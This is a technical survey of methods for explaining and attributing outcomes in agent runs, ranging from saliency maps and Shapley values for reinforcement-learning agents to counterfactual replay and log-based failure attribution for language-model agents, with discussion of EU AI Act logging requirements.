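$$\left|\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

which is how fast the score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. These maps are quick to compute but often hard to read. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, suggest a reason: following the gradient tends to produce images that the game would never show.

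Their own method blurs a small patch of the screen, which makes the policy less certain of what is there. If $I$ is the original frame and $I'$ is the frame blurred around position $(i,j)$, the saliency of that position is

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z(I) - z(I') \rVert^2$$

where $z$ lists the scores of all the actions. Using the network's value estimate in place of $z$ gives a second map, which shows what its prediction of future reward depends on. Saulières also counts 15 works that take saliency from a network's attention weights.

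Each of these maps describes one decision. A bright patch means that changing that part of the observation would change the network's output at that moment, even if every available action would lead to the same outcome.

Greydanus and colleagues tested their maps on agents with a known flaw. They added a few pixels to the screen that revealed a strong player's most likely next action, then trained agents to imitate that player. Control agents saw random values in the same place. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games. They also asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. With maps, the share who chose the agent that relied on the hints fell from 48 to 26 percent, and the share who chose the control rose from 36 to 58 percent.

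This was a favourable test because the hints had a fixed place on the screen and no other role in the game. Some of the paper's other conclusions are harder to check. In Pong, the map of a strong agent highlighted little except the agent's own paddle as the ball approached. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited a predictable opponent, but they did not test this by changing the opponent or the ball's path.

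### Testing the conclusions people draw

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, 46 claims in all. Every claim treated the bright areas of the map as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further or more direct experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy.

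They then tested three claims of their own, using versions of the Atari games Breakout and Amidar whose internal state they could edit. Moving an object produces a screen that the game could draw, but blurring pixels does not. They made gradient maps, blur maps and maps that mask whole objects.

The first claim was that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels. Players of Breakout bounce a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. But saliency on the tunnel weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. Reflecting the bricks, ball and paddle together didn't reproduce the original pattern either.

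The second claim concerned Amidar, a maze game in which the saliency maps often showed the score as brightly as the player's own figure, perhaps because the agent used the score to keep track of its route. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, and made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency never exceeded 0.29 for any kind of map. So the score affected how the agent played, as the maps suggested, but its brightness did not indicate how much harm a particular change would do.

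The third claim was that the agent notices enemies when they come close. In ordinary play, nearer enemies were somewhat brighter on blur maps, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations weakened to between −0.13 and 0.13. Distance therefore had little or no effect on saliency, and something else must explain most of the pattern in ordinary play.

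Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses that researchers should then test by experiment. Their results are stronger evidence against people's interpretations of the maps than against the maps themselves. For example, if an agent has learned to use a tunnel only when it is on the right, an accurate map should change when the tunnel moves to the left.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods that make saliency maps by altering the image, using 1,000 states from each of four games. In one test, they replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, which should greatly change any map that reflects what the network learned. The blur maps changed too little when the last layer, which has the most influence on the choice of action, was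 randomised. This is probably because the blur formula adds up changes in the scores of all the actions. Counting only the change in the chosen action's score largely solved the problem.

In the other test, the researchers covered the whole screen, uncovered the pixels in order of saliency, and measured how quickly the network's preference for its original action returned. No method did well in every version of this test. When random noise covered the screen, a random order worked better than any of the maps in two of the four games. Two methods improved when Huber and colleagues changed how those methods hide pixels, but the changed versions did about as badly as random maps when the screen was covered in black.

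The tests also showed that maps can mix two kinds of influence. The networks were estimating Q-values, which depend on how good the situation is as well as on how good the action is. A game's score helps predict how good the situation is, and most of the methods regularly highlighted it. SARFA, the one method designed to isolate the chosen action, never highlighted the score in the maps that Huber and colleagues examined. A highlighted score may therefore mean only that the network uses it to predict reward. Several years later, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency in this field as mainly an exploratory tool.

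### Separating the action, the return and the prediction

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate these influences by treating the features of an observation, such as speed or position, as the contributors in a Shapley calculation. This requires a rule for how the policy would act if it could see only some features. They average its choices over the states it visits that match the features it can see:

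$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s')$$

Here $s_C$ is the visible part of state $s$, and $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s'$ when it sees those values. The Shapley formula can then divide up any of three differences between seeing every feature and seeing none:

- the change in the probability of the chosen action;
- the change in expected return if the policy has limited sight in this one state and acts normally everywhere else;
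- the change in an observer's prediction of the return, with the policy's behaviour left alone.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the difference with a vehicle that follows road signs. Each sign gives a direction and a distance. At the first junction, both turns lead to the goal by routes of equal length. At the second, the wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map. The vehicle loses 1 point for every action and gains 10 for reaching the goal, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Suppose the vehicle reads only the direction and turns at random if the direction is hidden. The table gives the Shapley values of direction and distance.

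| What we explain | Direction, first junction | Distance, first junction | Direction, second junction | Distance, second junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expected return | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Predicted return | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The direction influences the turn equally at both junctions, but it affects the return only at the second. The distance never affects the vehicle's actions or return, but it helps an observer predict the return because it reveals which junction the vehicle has reached.

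Researchers had previously applied Shapley values to value functions, which explains only the value function's prediction. For example, a perfect player of noughts and crosses always draws against another perfect player. Its value function predicts a draw from every position, so no square on the board gets any credit. But if the player can't see that the opponent has two marks in a row, it may lose because it doesn't block them. Shapley values for expected return give those two squares credit.

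A feature can also have a small influence on the action but a large one on the return. In a task from the 2023 paper, a taxi loses 10 extra points for trying to pick up a passenger in the wrong place. Suppose the taxi can see its column but not its row, and it would attempt a pick-up in one of the five possible rows. If the rows are equally likely, hiding the row adds a 0.2 chance of a mistaken pick-up, which lowers the return by 2 points on average. Seeing the row contributes a lot to the return mainly because it prevents this unlikely but heavily penalized action.

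The results depend on what we assume about missing features. The averaging rule gives direction and distance on the road signs 0.25 each for the turn, even though the vehicle never reads the distance, because either feature is enough to predict the turn in the two states it visits. The alternative is to fill in missing features with values from other moments, regardless of the visible features. An input that the policy doesn't read then gets zero, but the calculation has to include impossible signs, such as one that points right with 2 miles to go. Beechey and colleagues prefer the averaging rule, partly because neural networks tend to use all their inputs to some degree. But giving half the credit to an unread sensor is a serious drawback for an engineer deciding which sensor to repair.

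Exact calculation soon takes too much computation. A version of Minesweeper in the 2023 paper has 16 squares and about 175,000 states. Explaining the return from every state would require an expected return for each combination of state and visible squares, about 11.5 billion in total. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) instead train one network to estimate the return for any such combination and another to predict the Shapley values directly.

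Even exact values concern the expected return, so they would be the same whether or not a particular run ended in a crash.

### When one observation causes another

Saliency maps change one part of the observation and leave the rest alone, even where the parts depend on each other. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, let the other features respond. They measure the importance of feature $i$ as

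$$w_i = \frac{\big|A_{s_i+\delta} - a\big|}{\delta}$$

where $a$ is the actual action and $A_{s_i+\delta}$ is the action the policy would have taken, with the same noise, if the feature had been larger by $\delta$ and everything that depends on it had changed too.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a car observes its speed, its distance from the start and its distance from the goal. It accelerates until it is close enough to the goal, then brakes. The policy uses only the distance from the goal, so a saliency map gives the distance from the start zero importance. Their method gives both distances the same importance, which peaks at 0.502 around the moment the car begins to brake.

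The causal measure suits questions about the car's position. If the car had been further along the road, both distances would have been different and it would have braked sooner. The saliency map suits questions about the sensor for the distance from the start. If only that sensor had failed, the car would have driven exactly as before.

Wang and colleagues also link copies of the causal model from one step to the next to measure how earlier observations and actions influenced a later choice. In a game of blackjack, past actions mattered more to the last decision the closer they were to it. Someone must specify which variables affect which, and the method learns the strength of those effects from recorded runs. It works poorly on images, which contain too many interacting variables. Its scores explain the choice of action, or that action's Q-value, but not how the run ended.

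The action influence models of Madumal and colleagues trace an action forward to its intended result. For StarCraft II, a person first draws a graph linking nine variables, such as the numbers of workers, buildings and destroyed enemy units. Each arrow is labelled with the action that makes it apply. For example, the number of supply depots affects the number of army units only when the agent trains a unit. The method uses regression to estimate the size of each effect while the agent learns to play. It then explains an action by following the arrows to the reward, leaving out the middle of a long chain.

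Such a chain shows what an action was for, but not how much each observation influenced it. For a policy that waters crops, the explanation might be that watering increases the weight of the crop and so the harvest. Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't quantify how much the day's humidity influenced the action. An explanation also can't include a cause that the person drawing the graph forgot. Kekić and colleagues reduce this risk by learning their simplified model of actions, environment and reward from data.

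### Letting the altered run continue

Small changes in each action can add up to a large change in the outcome. Suppose a camera fault makes the delivery robot steer one degree off course as it crosses a 20-metre bridge. No single action changes much, so a saliency map would show almost nothing. But by the far end the robot is 35 centimetres off course, which may be enough to put a wheel over the edge. In an open yard, the same robot might swerve sharply at a reflection and still deliver its parcel.

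To measure the effect on the outcome, we have to alter the input and let the run continue, so that the policy responds to the situations its changed actions create. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, do this for a vision-language-action policy, a robot controller that takes in images and a written instruction and produces movements. Their policy has four inputs: a camera watching the scene, a camera on the robot's wrist, readings of the robot's own position, and the instruction. The method works as follows:

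1. Record a successful run and divide it into phases wherever the robot's movements change markedly. The 30 simulated tasks had three to six phases each.
2. Treat each input in each phase as a separate block, so that a task with five phases has 20 blocks.
3. Start the task again and replace the inputs in some blocks with uninformative ones, such as an average image or an empty instruction. In all other blocks, the policy receives fresh observations of wherever the robot now is.
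4. Record whether the task succeeds, and use Shapley values to divide the success among the blocks.

Kim and Park sample 128 random orders of the blocks, which takes 2,688 runs for a task with 20 blocks. In a small artificial problem where they could calculate the exact values, 128 orders gave an average error below 0.03.

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed between phases. In one group of tasks, the instruction mattered most at the beginning, and the wrist camera and position readings became more important later. A single score for each input over the whole run would hide this pattern.

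Kim and Park then checked whether the rankings identified the inputs that success depended on. They replaced the one to five highest-ranked blocks and measured the loss of success. They also tested keeping only those blocks and replacing all the others. Higher scores are better in both tests.

| How the blocks were ranked | Success lost by replacing the top blocks | Success regained by keeping only the top blocks |
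|---|---|---|
| Shapley values across all phases | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Loss of success from replacing one block | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| At random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The full method was clearly better on both tests than ranking by the immediate change in the action, the quantity closest to saliency. Its lead over Shapley values within each phase was not statistically clear. Replacing one block at a time and letting the run continue did almost as well on the first test, so most of the improvement there seems to come from measuring the outcome rather than from the Shapley calculation. The low scores in the last column mean that even the five best blocks were rarely enough for the robot to succeed.

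Replacing one block at a time can also underestimate the effect of inputs that serve as backups. In pairs of blocks that seemed to duplicate each other, the later block raised the chance of success by 0.025 when the earlier block was intact and by 0.082 when the earlier block was replaced.

The distance between the altered and original paths is a poor proxy for the outcome. In a smaller set of duplicate pairs, replacing the earlier input moved the robot's gripper an average of 2.4 centimetres from its original path at first and 10.5 centimetres later. Yet in 62.5 percent of the pairs that Kim and Park examined for recovery, the later input made up for the lost one without bringing the gripper back towards that path, so the robot did the task another way.

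The experiments cover one policy in simulation, and that policy would never normally see an average image. Kim and Park repeated the analysis with grey, blurred and noisy images. The rankings were similar, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82, but the sizes of the scores depended on the replacement image.

They leave failed runs to future work. Their method starts from a success and removes information. An engineer investigating a failure would instead need to correct a suspect input, for example by removing glare from an image, and see whether the robot then succeeds. The two experiments can identify different inputs. A robot may be unable to grasp anything without its wrist camera, even though that camera worked perfectly in the run where the robot dropped the bowl.

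## Rerunning language-model agents to find the step that mattered

A language-model agent makes its decisions from text, so an engineer who has saved the text can return the agent to any decision in a failed run and let it continue from there. This is much easier than returning a robot and the objects around it to their earlier positions. Several methods of this kind, published in 2026, differ in what they change and what they hold fixed afterwards, and these choices can determine which step is blamed for the failure.

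### A run of text as a causal model

*Causal Agent Replay*, by Jaineet Shah, treats an agent's run as a causal model. The action $a_k$ at step $k$ depends on the policy and on the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and all messages so far. The tool's result then joins the messages, so it can affect every later action. A user-supplied function scores the outcome $y$ between 0 and 1. For example, the score might be 1 if a support agent issued a refund it should have refused.

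The method offers five interventions on a step:

- draw the action again from the unchanged policy;
- force a chosen action;
- replace the result that a tool returned;
- edit the earlier messages;
- switch to a different model from that step onward.

If an agent issues a wrong refund, an engineer could replace the tool's result to test whether bad order data misled the agent, edit the messages to test whether a hidden instruction did, or switch models to test whether another model would have made the same mistake. After each change, the agent makes all its later decisions again.

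*Causal Agent Replay* attributes an outcome to steps using the first intervention, resampling. It keeps the steps before $k$ as recorded, draws the action at $k$ again, lets the agent run to the end, and repeats this many times. It estimates the step's effect, with a confidence interval, as the difference between the share of bad outcomes in these reruns and the outcome of the recorded run. The policy serves as its own baseline, so nobody has to propose an alternative action.

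### Redrawing one step redraws the rest

When we rerun an agent from an earlier step, it makes its later decisions again and may choose differently. Suppose a support agent looks up an order, wrongly decides to refund it and then calls the refund tool. If we resample the lookup, the agent also decides again whether to refund the order, and this time it may refuse. The lookup will then appear to have affected the outcome, although it had nothing to do with the mistake.

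*Causal Agent Replay* chooses the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, rather than the step with the largest effect, and treats it as the point where the agent committed itself to the outcome. In the refund example, this rule selects the decision to refund rather than the later tool call. Redrawing the decision often prevents the refund, but redrawing the call doesn't, because the call normally follows from the decision.

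Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step run where the middle step determined the outcome. The rule found that step, and redrawing the step after it had no significant effect. Shah's other test was the two-mistake failure for which Shapley values divided the blame correctly. Both tests check that the code calculates correctly on tiny examples with known answers. They can't show that failures of real agents have a single point of commitment.

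### Keeping the chance events of the original run

The lookup gets its misleading score because the agent makes its later decisions with fresh random draws. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, compares this with two alternatives. In all three, we redraw the action at step $k$ and subtract the recorded outcome $y$ from the average new outcome:

$$\text{TE}_{\text{fresh}}(k) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid a_k \text{ redrawn, later noise fresh}\,] - y$$
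$$\text{TE}_{\text{orig}}(k) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid a_k \text{ redrawn, later noise as recorded}\,] - y$$
$$\text{DE}(k) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid a_k \text{ redrawn, later actions as recorded}\,] - y$$

The first two are total effects and the third is a direct effect. Mahale defines the mediated effect as $\text{TE}_{\text{orig}} - \text{DE}$, so the direct and mediated effects always add up to $\text{TE}_{\text{orig}}$.

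An artificial run of four steps shows how much the choice matters. Each action is 0 or 1:

1. An idle step picks 0 or 1 at random, and nothing depends on it.
2. A retrieval picks 0 or 1 at random.
3. Another idle step picks 0 or 1 at random.
4. A tool call copies the retrieval with probability 0.9 and does the opposite with probability 0.1.

The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the tool call. In the recorded run, the retrieval was 1, the tool call copied it, and the outcome was 1.

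| Step | Total effect, fresh noise | Total effect, original noise | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

With fresh noise, redrawing the retrieval makes 0 and 1 equally likely for both the retrieval and the tool call, so the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing the first idle step has no effect by itself, but the agent then repeats the retrieval with a new random draw, so the average outcome also falls to 0.5. The second idle step gets the same score as the tool call for the same reason. Mahale proves that these scores are equal in every run of this chain, so no number of reruns can distinguish the idle steps from the steps that matter.

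With the original noise, redrawing an idle step changes no other action, so its effect is exactly zero. If we redraw the retrieval, half of the draws give 1 and change nothing. The other half give 0, the tool call copies the 0, and the outcome falls to 0. The average effect is −0.5. To find the direct effect, we redraw the retrieval but keep the tool call at 1. The outcome is then 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The remaining −0.25 passes through the tool call.

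### When a decisive step scores zero

Reusing the original noise removes false effects, but it can also hide a real one. In one run in ten, the tool call takes the opposite value from the retrieval. Suppose the retrieval was 1, the tool call was 0 and the outcome was 0.5. If we change the retrieval to 0 and keep the noise, the tool call becomes 1 and the outcome is still 0.5. The retrieval's total effect is zero, although its direct effect is −0.25. Fresh noise doesn't help, because the reruns also average 0.5. The delivery robot with two icy bridges is a similar case.

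An exact zero requires the direct and mediated effects to be equally strong. When Mahale gave the retrieval and the tool call unequal weights in the outcome, no exact zeros occurred. But unequal weights can still give a misleading result. With a weight of 0.4 for the retrieval and 0.6 for the tool call, the retrieval's total and direct effects in the same run would have opposite signs, at 0.1 and −0.2.

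Opposing effects are plausible in real systems. Mahale gives the example of a retrieved document that supports approving an application but also leads a later check to raise a flag. In such cases, the share of an effect that passed through later steps is meaningless. In one version of the chain, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is 0.40, so the total is 0.30 and the mediated "share" is 133 percent. Mahale had planned to use this share in an experiment on whether ordinary monitoring data point to the steps with the largest effects. The revised plan excludes steps where the share is meaningless and reports how many there were. Mahale has not yet run the experiment, for lack of a live system to test.

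An effect of zero can also mean that redrawing never changed the action, as would happen if the tool call always copied the retrieval. Mahale therefore recommends reporting each effect together with how often a redraw changes the action.

Direct effects need a similar warning because they can depend on runs that would hardly ever happen. When we change the retrieval to 0 and hold the tool call at 1, the call doesn't match the retrieval, which happens one time in ten under this policy. If the policy copied the retrieval 99 percent of the time, the direct effect would depend on a mismatch that happens one time in a hundred. Mahale suggests reporting this probability, calculated only for the reruns where the action changed. An average over all reruns is always one half in this chain, however unlikely the altered runs are.

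### Two rules that choose different steps

Mahale compared two rules for choosing a single step in 60 simulated runs of the chain. The commitment rule from *Causal Agent Replay* selected the tool call in all 60. The other rule, which picks the step with the largest total effect under the original noise, selected the retrieval in 52. The rules select the same step only when the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval, because the retrieval then scores zero.

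Mahale considers both answers defensible because the rules identify different kinds of steps. The commitment rule finds the last step where deciding again could still have changed the outcome, and the other rule finds the step whose own action made the most difference. An engineer who wants to add a final check before any harm is done would put it at the tool call, while one who wants to correct the mistake itself would start with the retrieval.

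However, small details can change which step the commitment rule selects. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, redrawing the call would change nothing and the rule would select the retrieval. An occasional slip is enough to make the rule select the tool call instead, even though its effect is only a tenth as large. In ten reruns, there is a 35 percent chance that the tool call never slips, in which case the rule would miss it. An engineer who uses more reruns may therefore get a later step.

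### What a replay needs in practice

The text of a run is often not enough to restore it. Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that restoring a run also requires snapshots of the environment and random seeds, because of hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services. For example, if a customer has cancelled an order since the recorded run, an agent that looks up the order again will get a different result. Mahale proposes logging the outside data each tool read and when it was read.

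Tools with side effects are a further obstacle, because rerunning a refund step 100 times could issue 100 refunds. *Causal Agent Replay* avoids this by using simulated tools, but these have to return plausible results for calls that the agent never made in the recorded run. Mahale proposes that developers label each tool as safe or unsafe to rerun, and that the replay block calls to unsafe tools and record each blocked call.

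The outcome also needs a stable definition. If a language model grades the runs, inconsistency in its grading adds to every measured effect, so both papers favor a fixed rule.

#### Sharing random draws between different texts

Keeping the original noise means reusing the random numbers that the model used to choose each token (a word or part of a word). A common method gives each token an interval as long as its probability and picks the token whose interval contains the random number. A simulator can choose the next state the same way. Once we change a step, the agent continues from a different text and the intervals move, so the same random number can pick a different token. *Causal Agent Replay* doesn't measure direct effects because sharing randomness between diverging texts is hard.

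Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the recorded run, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 after the change. Only 0.1 of the probability has moved from the first token to the third, but this shifts the second token's interval from 0.5–0.8 to 0.4–0.7. The same random number therefore picks the same token with probability 0.8, although 0.9 is possible. Reordering the tokens can change the 0.8, just as the order of states changed the counterfactuals for environments.

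Maximal coupling reaches the best possible value by keeping the recorded token as often as the new probabilities allow. In the example, it keeps the first token with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and always keeps the second and third. It needs both the original and new probabilities, so if the log doesn't contain the original ones, the replay has to process the recorded text as well as the new text.

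Mahale compared the two methods on artificial probabilities for 32 tokens. When 18 percent of the probability had moved, maximal coupling produced the same token with probability 0.821, and reusing the random number did so with probability 0.412. In further tests with up to 100,000 tokens, agreement fell as low as 0.0044 with the reused number but stayed at 0.82 with maximal coupling. Mahale has not tried either method on a language model. Even if every token matched with probability 0.82, ten in a row would match only about 14 percent of the time.

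Higher agreement doesn't make a replay more accurate, though. Both methods give every token the correct probability, so they are two causal models that nobody could distinguish by looking at the agent's ordinary output, like the models of the two lifts. If the agent's software picked tokens by interval, reusing its random numbers shows what it would have written. Maximal coupling is easier to defend as a way to reduce noise in an estimate than as an account of what this agent would have done.

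Whichever method they use, developers should derive each random number from the run and the step rather than take the next one in a sequence, so that one extra draw doesn't shift all the later ones.

#### Outputs that change with server load

A language model may give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

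The differences come from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the batch size can determine which one the model picks.

The researchers wrote versions of the underlying calculations that add numbers in the same order regardless of load. With these, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a test with a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same approach to SGLang, software for running language models on servers. The results may still change with a different graphics processor or software version, so a replay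 needs the same setup as the original run.

People who use a model through a company's servers usually can't control any of this, but they can measure it by replaying a run unchanged and counting how often the agent repeats its recorded actions, as *Causal Agent Replay* does. Mahale adds that nobody should report an effect smaller than the differences between these unchanged replays. Shah found that a model on a local machine repeats its runs exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed, which makes this setup more convenient.

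### Deleting one document

We can also change what the agent read and let it make its later decisions itself. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, did this with a small language model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. For each of 1,000 questions, they deleted one passage the agent had read and let it continue from that point. Repeating this for each passage gave 23,322 comparisons. They scored each deletion by combining its effects on the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns.

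One question asked for the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii, who had passed bills on global warming. The agent's first search found a passage naming Linda Lingle as the sixth governor. The passage doesn't mention her party, so it doesn't answer the question on its own, but the agent needed her name for its next search, which found the answer.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared the effect of deleting each passage with how much that passage alone helped a model answer the question. The two were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026. In 35.7 percent of cases, deleting the passage harmed the run even though the passage alone had not improved the answer. The researchers call such passages bridge evidence.

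The paper acknowledges that the 35.7 percent share of bridge passages follows from the near-zero correlation. Only 3.3 percent of passages helped on their own and 36.9 percent of deletions did harm, so two unrelated measures would give 0.967 × 0.369, or 35.7 percent. The measure of whether a passage helps on its own also varies little, because a single passage rarely answers a question that needs two facts. When the researchers used search-engine scores instead, the share of bridge passages was 27.2 percent and the correlation was still close to zero. That test left out the 59 percent of comparisons in which two such scores disagreed.

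The agent also probably did not need every passage whose deletion did harm. Final answers scored 0.02 higher on average after a deletion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing any passage changes the text from which the model continues, and this alone may make its next search better or worse. Deleting passages that could not have mattered would show how often this happens.

The researchers also tested whether passages help by supplying names for the next search. Names that distinguished relevant passages from irrelevant ones appeared in the next query 6.1 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for names found only in irrelevant passages. This fits the Lingle example. But names from bridge passages were no more likely to appear in the next query than names from other passages, so the test doesn't establish that bridge passages generally help by supplying names.

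### Replacing a step with a better one

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for steps in a failed run whose correction would have made the run succeed. For each step, a language model proposes three small corrections, and the method works out what would have followed from each. A step scores 1 if at least one correction makes the run succeed, and 0 otherwise. Of the successful corrections, the method keeps the one closest to the original wording.

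The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 percent. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points the success rate of proposed corrections changed when the researchers stopped showing the correct answer to the model that wrote them.

| Task | Failed runs | Repaired | Check on the repair | Effect of hiding the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 330 | 52.4% | Language model's prediction | +0.6 |
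| Python programming | 488 | 41.2% | Running the code | +6.4 |
| Difficult web research | 146 | 21.9% | Language model's judgement | −21.2 |
| Medical web research | 335 | 44.5% | Language model's judgement | −6.0 |

Only the programming repairs were checked by running the result. For the web tasks, the researchers checked 30 repairs of each kind by hand. Of those they could judge, 91 percent of the repairs on difficult research tasks and 86 percent of those on medical tasks were correct.

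The main repair figures come from prompts that include the correct answer and an instruction not to use it directly. If a correction puts that answer into an intermediate step, a successful rerun would show only that the agent copied it. This seems to be a problem for difficult web research, where the success rate of the proposed corrections fell from 62.6 to 41.4 percent without the answer. Removing the answer did not seem to matter for mathematics and programming.

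A score of 1 is also weak evidence that a step caused the failure. It shows that a better step would have rescued the run, which may be true of many steps where the agent did nothing wrong. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that failures are usually local, with one to three responsible steps in many runs. But in a later test on 100 failed mathematics runs, with five proposed corrections per step, 615 steps, or about six per run, had at least two corrections that worked. This suggests that an expert correction can save a run at almost any point.

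The paper reports that a correction worked for 68 to 84 percent of the steps it identified. By its own definitions the figure should be 100 percent, since a step scores 1 only if a correction works. The lower figures could have come from a second round of corrections, but the paper doesn't describe one.

If the only goal is to repair a failure, finding the step that caused it may not be necessary. Letting the model criticise and rewrite its whole program fixed 80 percent of the programming failures, about twice as many as *CausalFlow* did, though with larger changes. The same approach fixed only 17 percent of failures in difficult web research and 4 percent in medical research.

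### The records that EU law will require

An investigator can replay a run only if somebody kept the necessary records. The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness, to be able to log events automatically (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification.

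The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. According to Mahale, a person affected by a high-risk system's decision has nevertheless had a right to an explanation since August 2026. That right covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not which internal step produced the result.

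Article 12 does not require the information a replay needs, such as the random draws, token probabilities, software version or outside data that the tools read. A technical standard may fill part of this gap, but Mahale could not examine the unpublished draft. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs also do not capture failures in how people delegate to an AI system and supervise it.

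Under *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so a description of the system may outlast the record of what it did by years. If an agent uses several companies' services, there may also be no one who has a record of the whole run. Mahale lists twelve requirements for records that would support causal attribution and considers the random draws the most important to plan for. Recording how the system generates them takes almost no effort if developers build it in from the start, but no one can add it afterwards.

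## Diagnosing failed language-model systems from their logs

Often nobody can reproduce an agent's failed run, because outside services have changed or the random draws weren't saved, so the log is the main evidence. Failure attribution is the task of identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failure, and most methods attempt it by reading the log. The systems being diagnosed usually consist of several language-model agents with different roles, such as an orchestrator that assigns work, a web searcher and a programmer.

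### The Who&When benchmark

Most research on this task uses Who&When, a benchmark from 2025 with 184 logs of failed runs. Each log has a label for one responsible agent and one decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If $Y$ is 1 when a run fails, and $a_t^*$ is a correct action at step $t$, the decisive step of a failed run is

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Y_{a_t \leftarrow a_t^*} = 0\,\}$$

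This is the but-for test applied to one step at a time, with a rule for choosing among the steps that pass.

Of the 184 logs, 126 come from automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 from teams that people designed. The first group averages 8.7 steps per log and the second 51.6 (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026, *CoLFA*), so we call them the short logs and the long logs.

Experts made the labels by reading the logs, discussing the cases they were unsure about and agreeing on an answer. They did not correct the suspected step and rerun the system, so the labels record what they believed about the counterfactual in the definition.

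The first tests asked GPT-4o to find the error in three ways: by reading the whole log at once, by reading one step at a time, and by repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. Reading the whole log at once gave the best accuracy for agents, 53.5 percent, and reading one step at a time gave the best accuracy for steps, 14.2 percent. People often quote these figures together, although they come from different methods. Both are averages over short and long logs, with and without access to the correct answer to the task.

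### Accuracy in late 2026

Luo and colleagues reran ten earlier methods on all 184 logs with newer models, giving each method the correct answer to the task. The table shows the percentage of steps that some of these methods and the researchers' own method, CoLFA, identified correctly with GLM-5.3-Flash.

| Method | Short logs | Long logs | All logs | Tokens per log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 12.7 | 3.4 | 9.8 | 8,200 |
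| One step at a time | 35.7 | 19.0 | 30.4 | 32,000 |
| Abduct, Act, Predict | 50.0 | 20.7 | 40.8 | 8,400 |
| DCFA | 43.7 | 20.7 | 36.4 | 141,200 |
| CORRECT | 53.2 | 25.9 | 44.6 | 20,600 |
| CoLFA | 54.8 | 29.3 | 46.7 | 7,100 |

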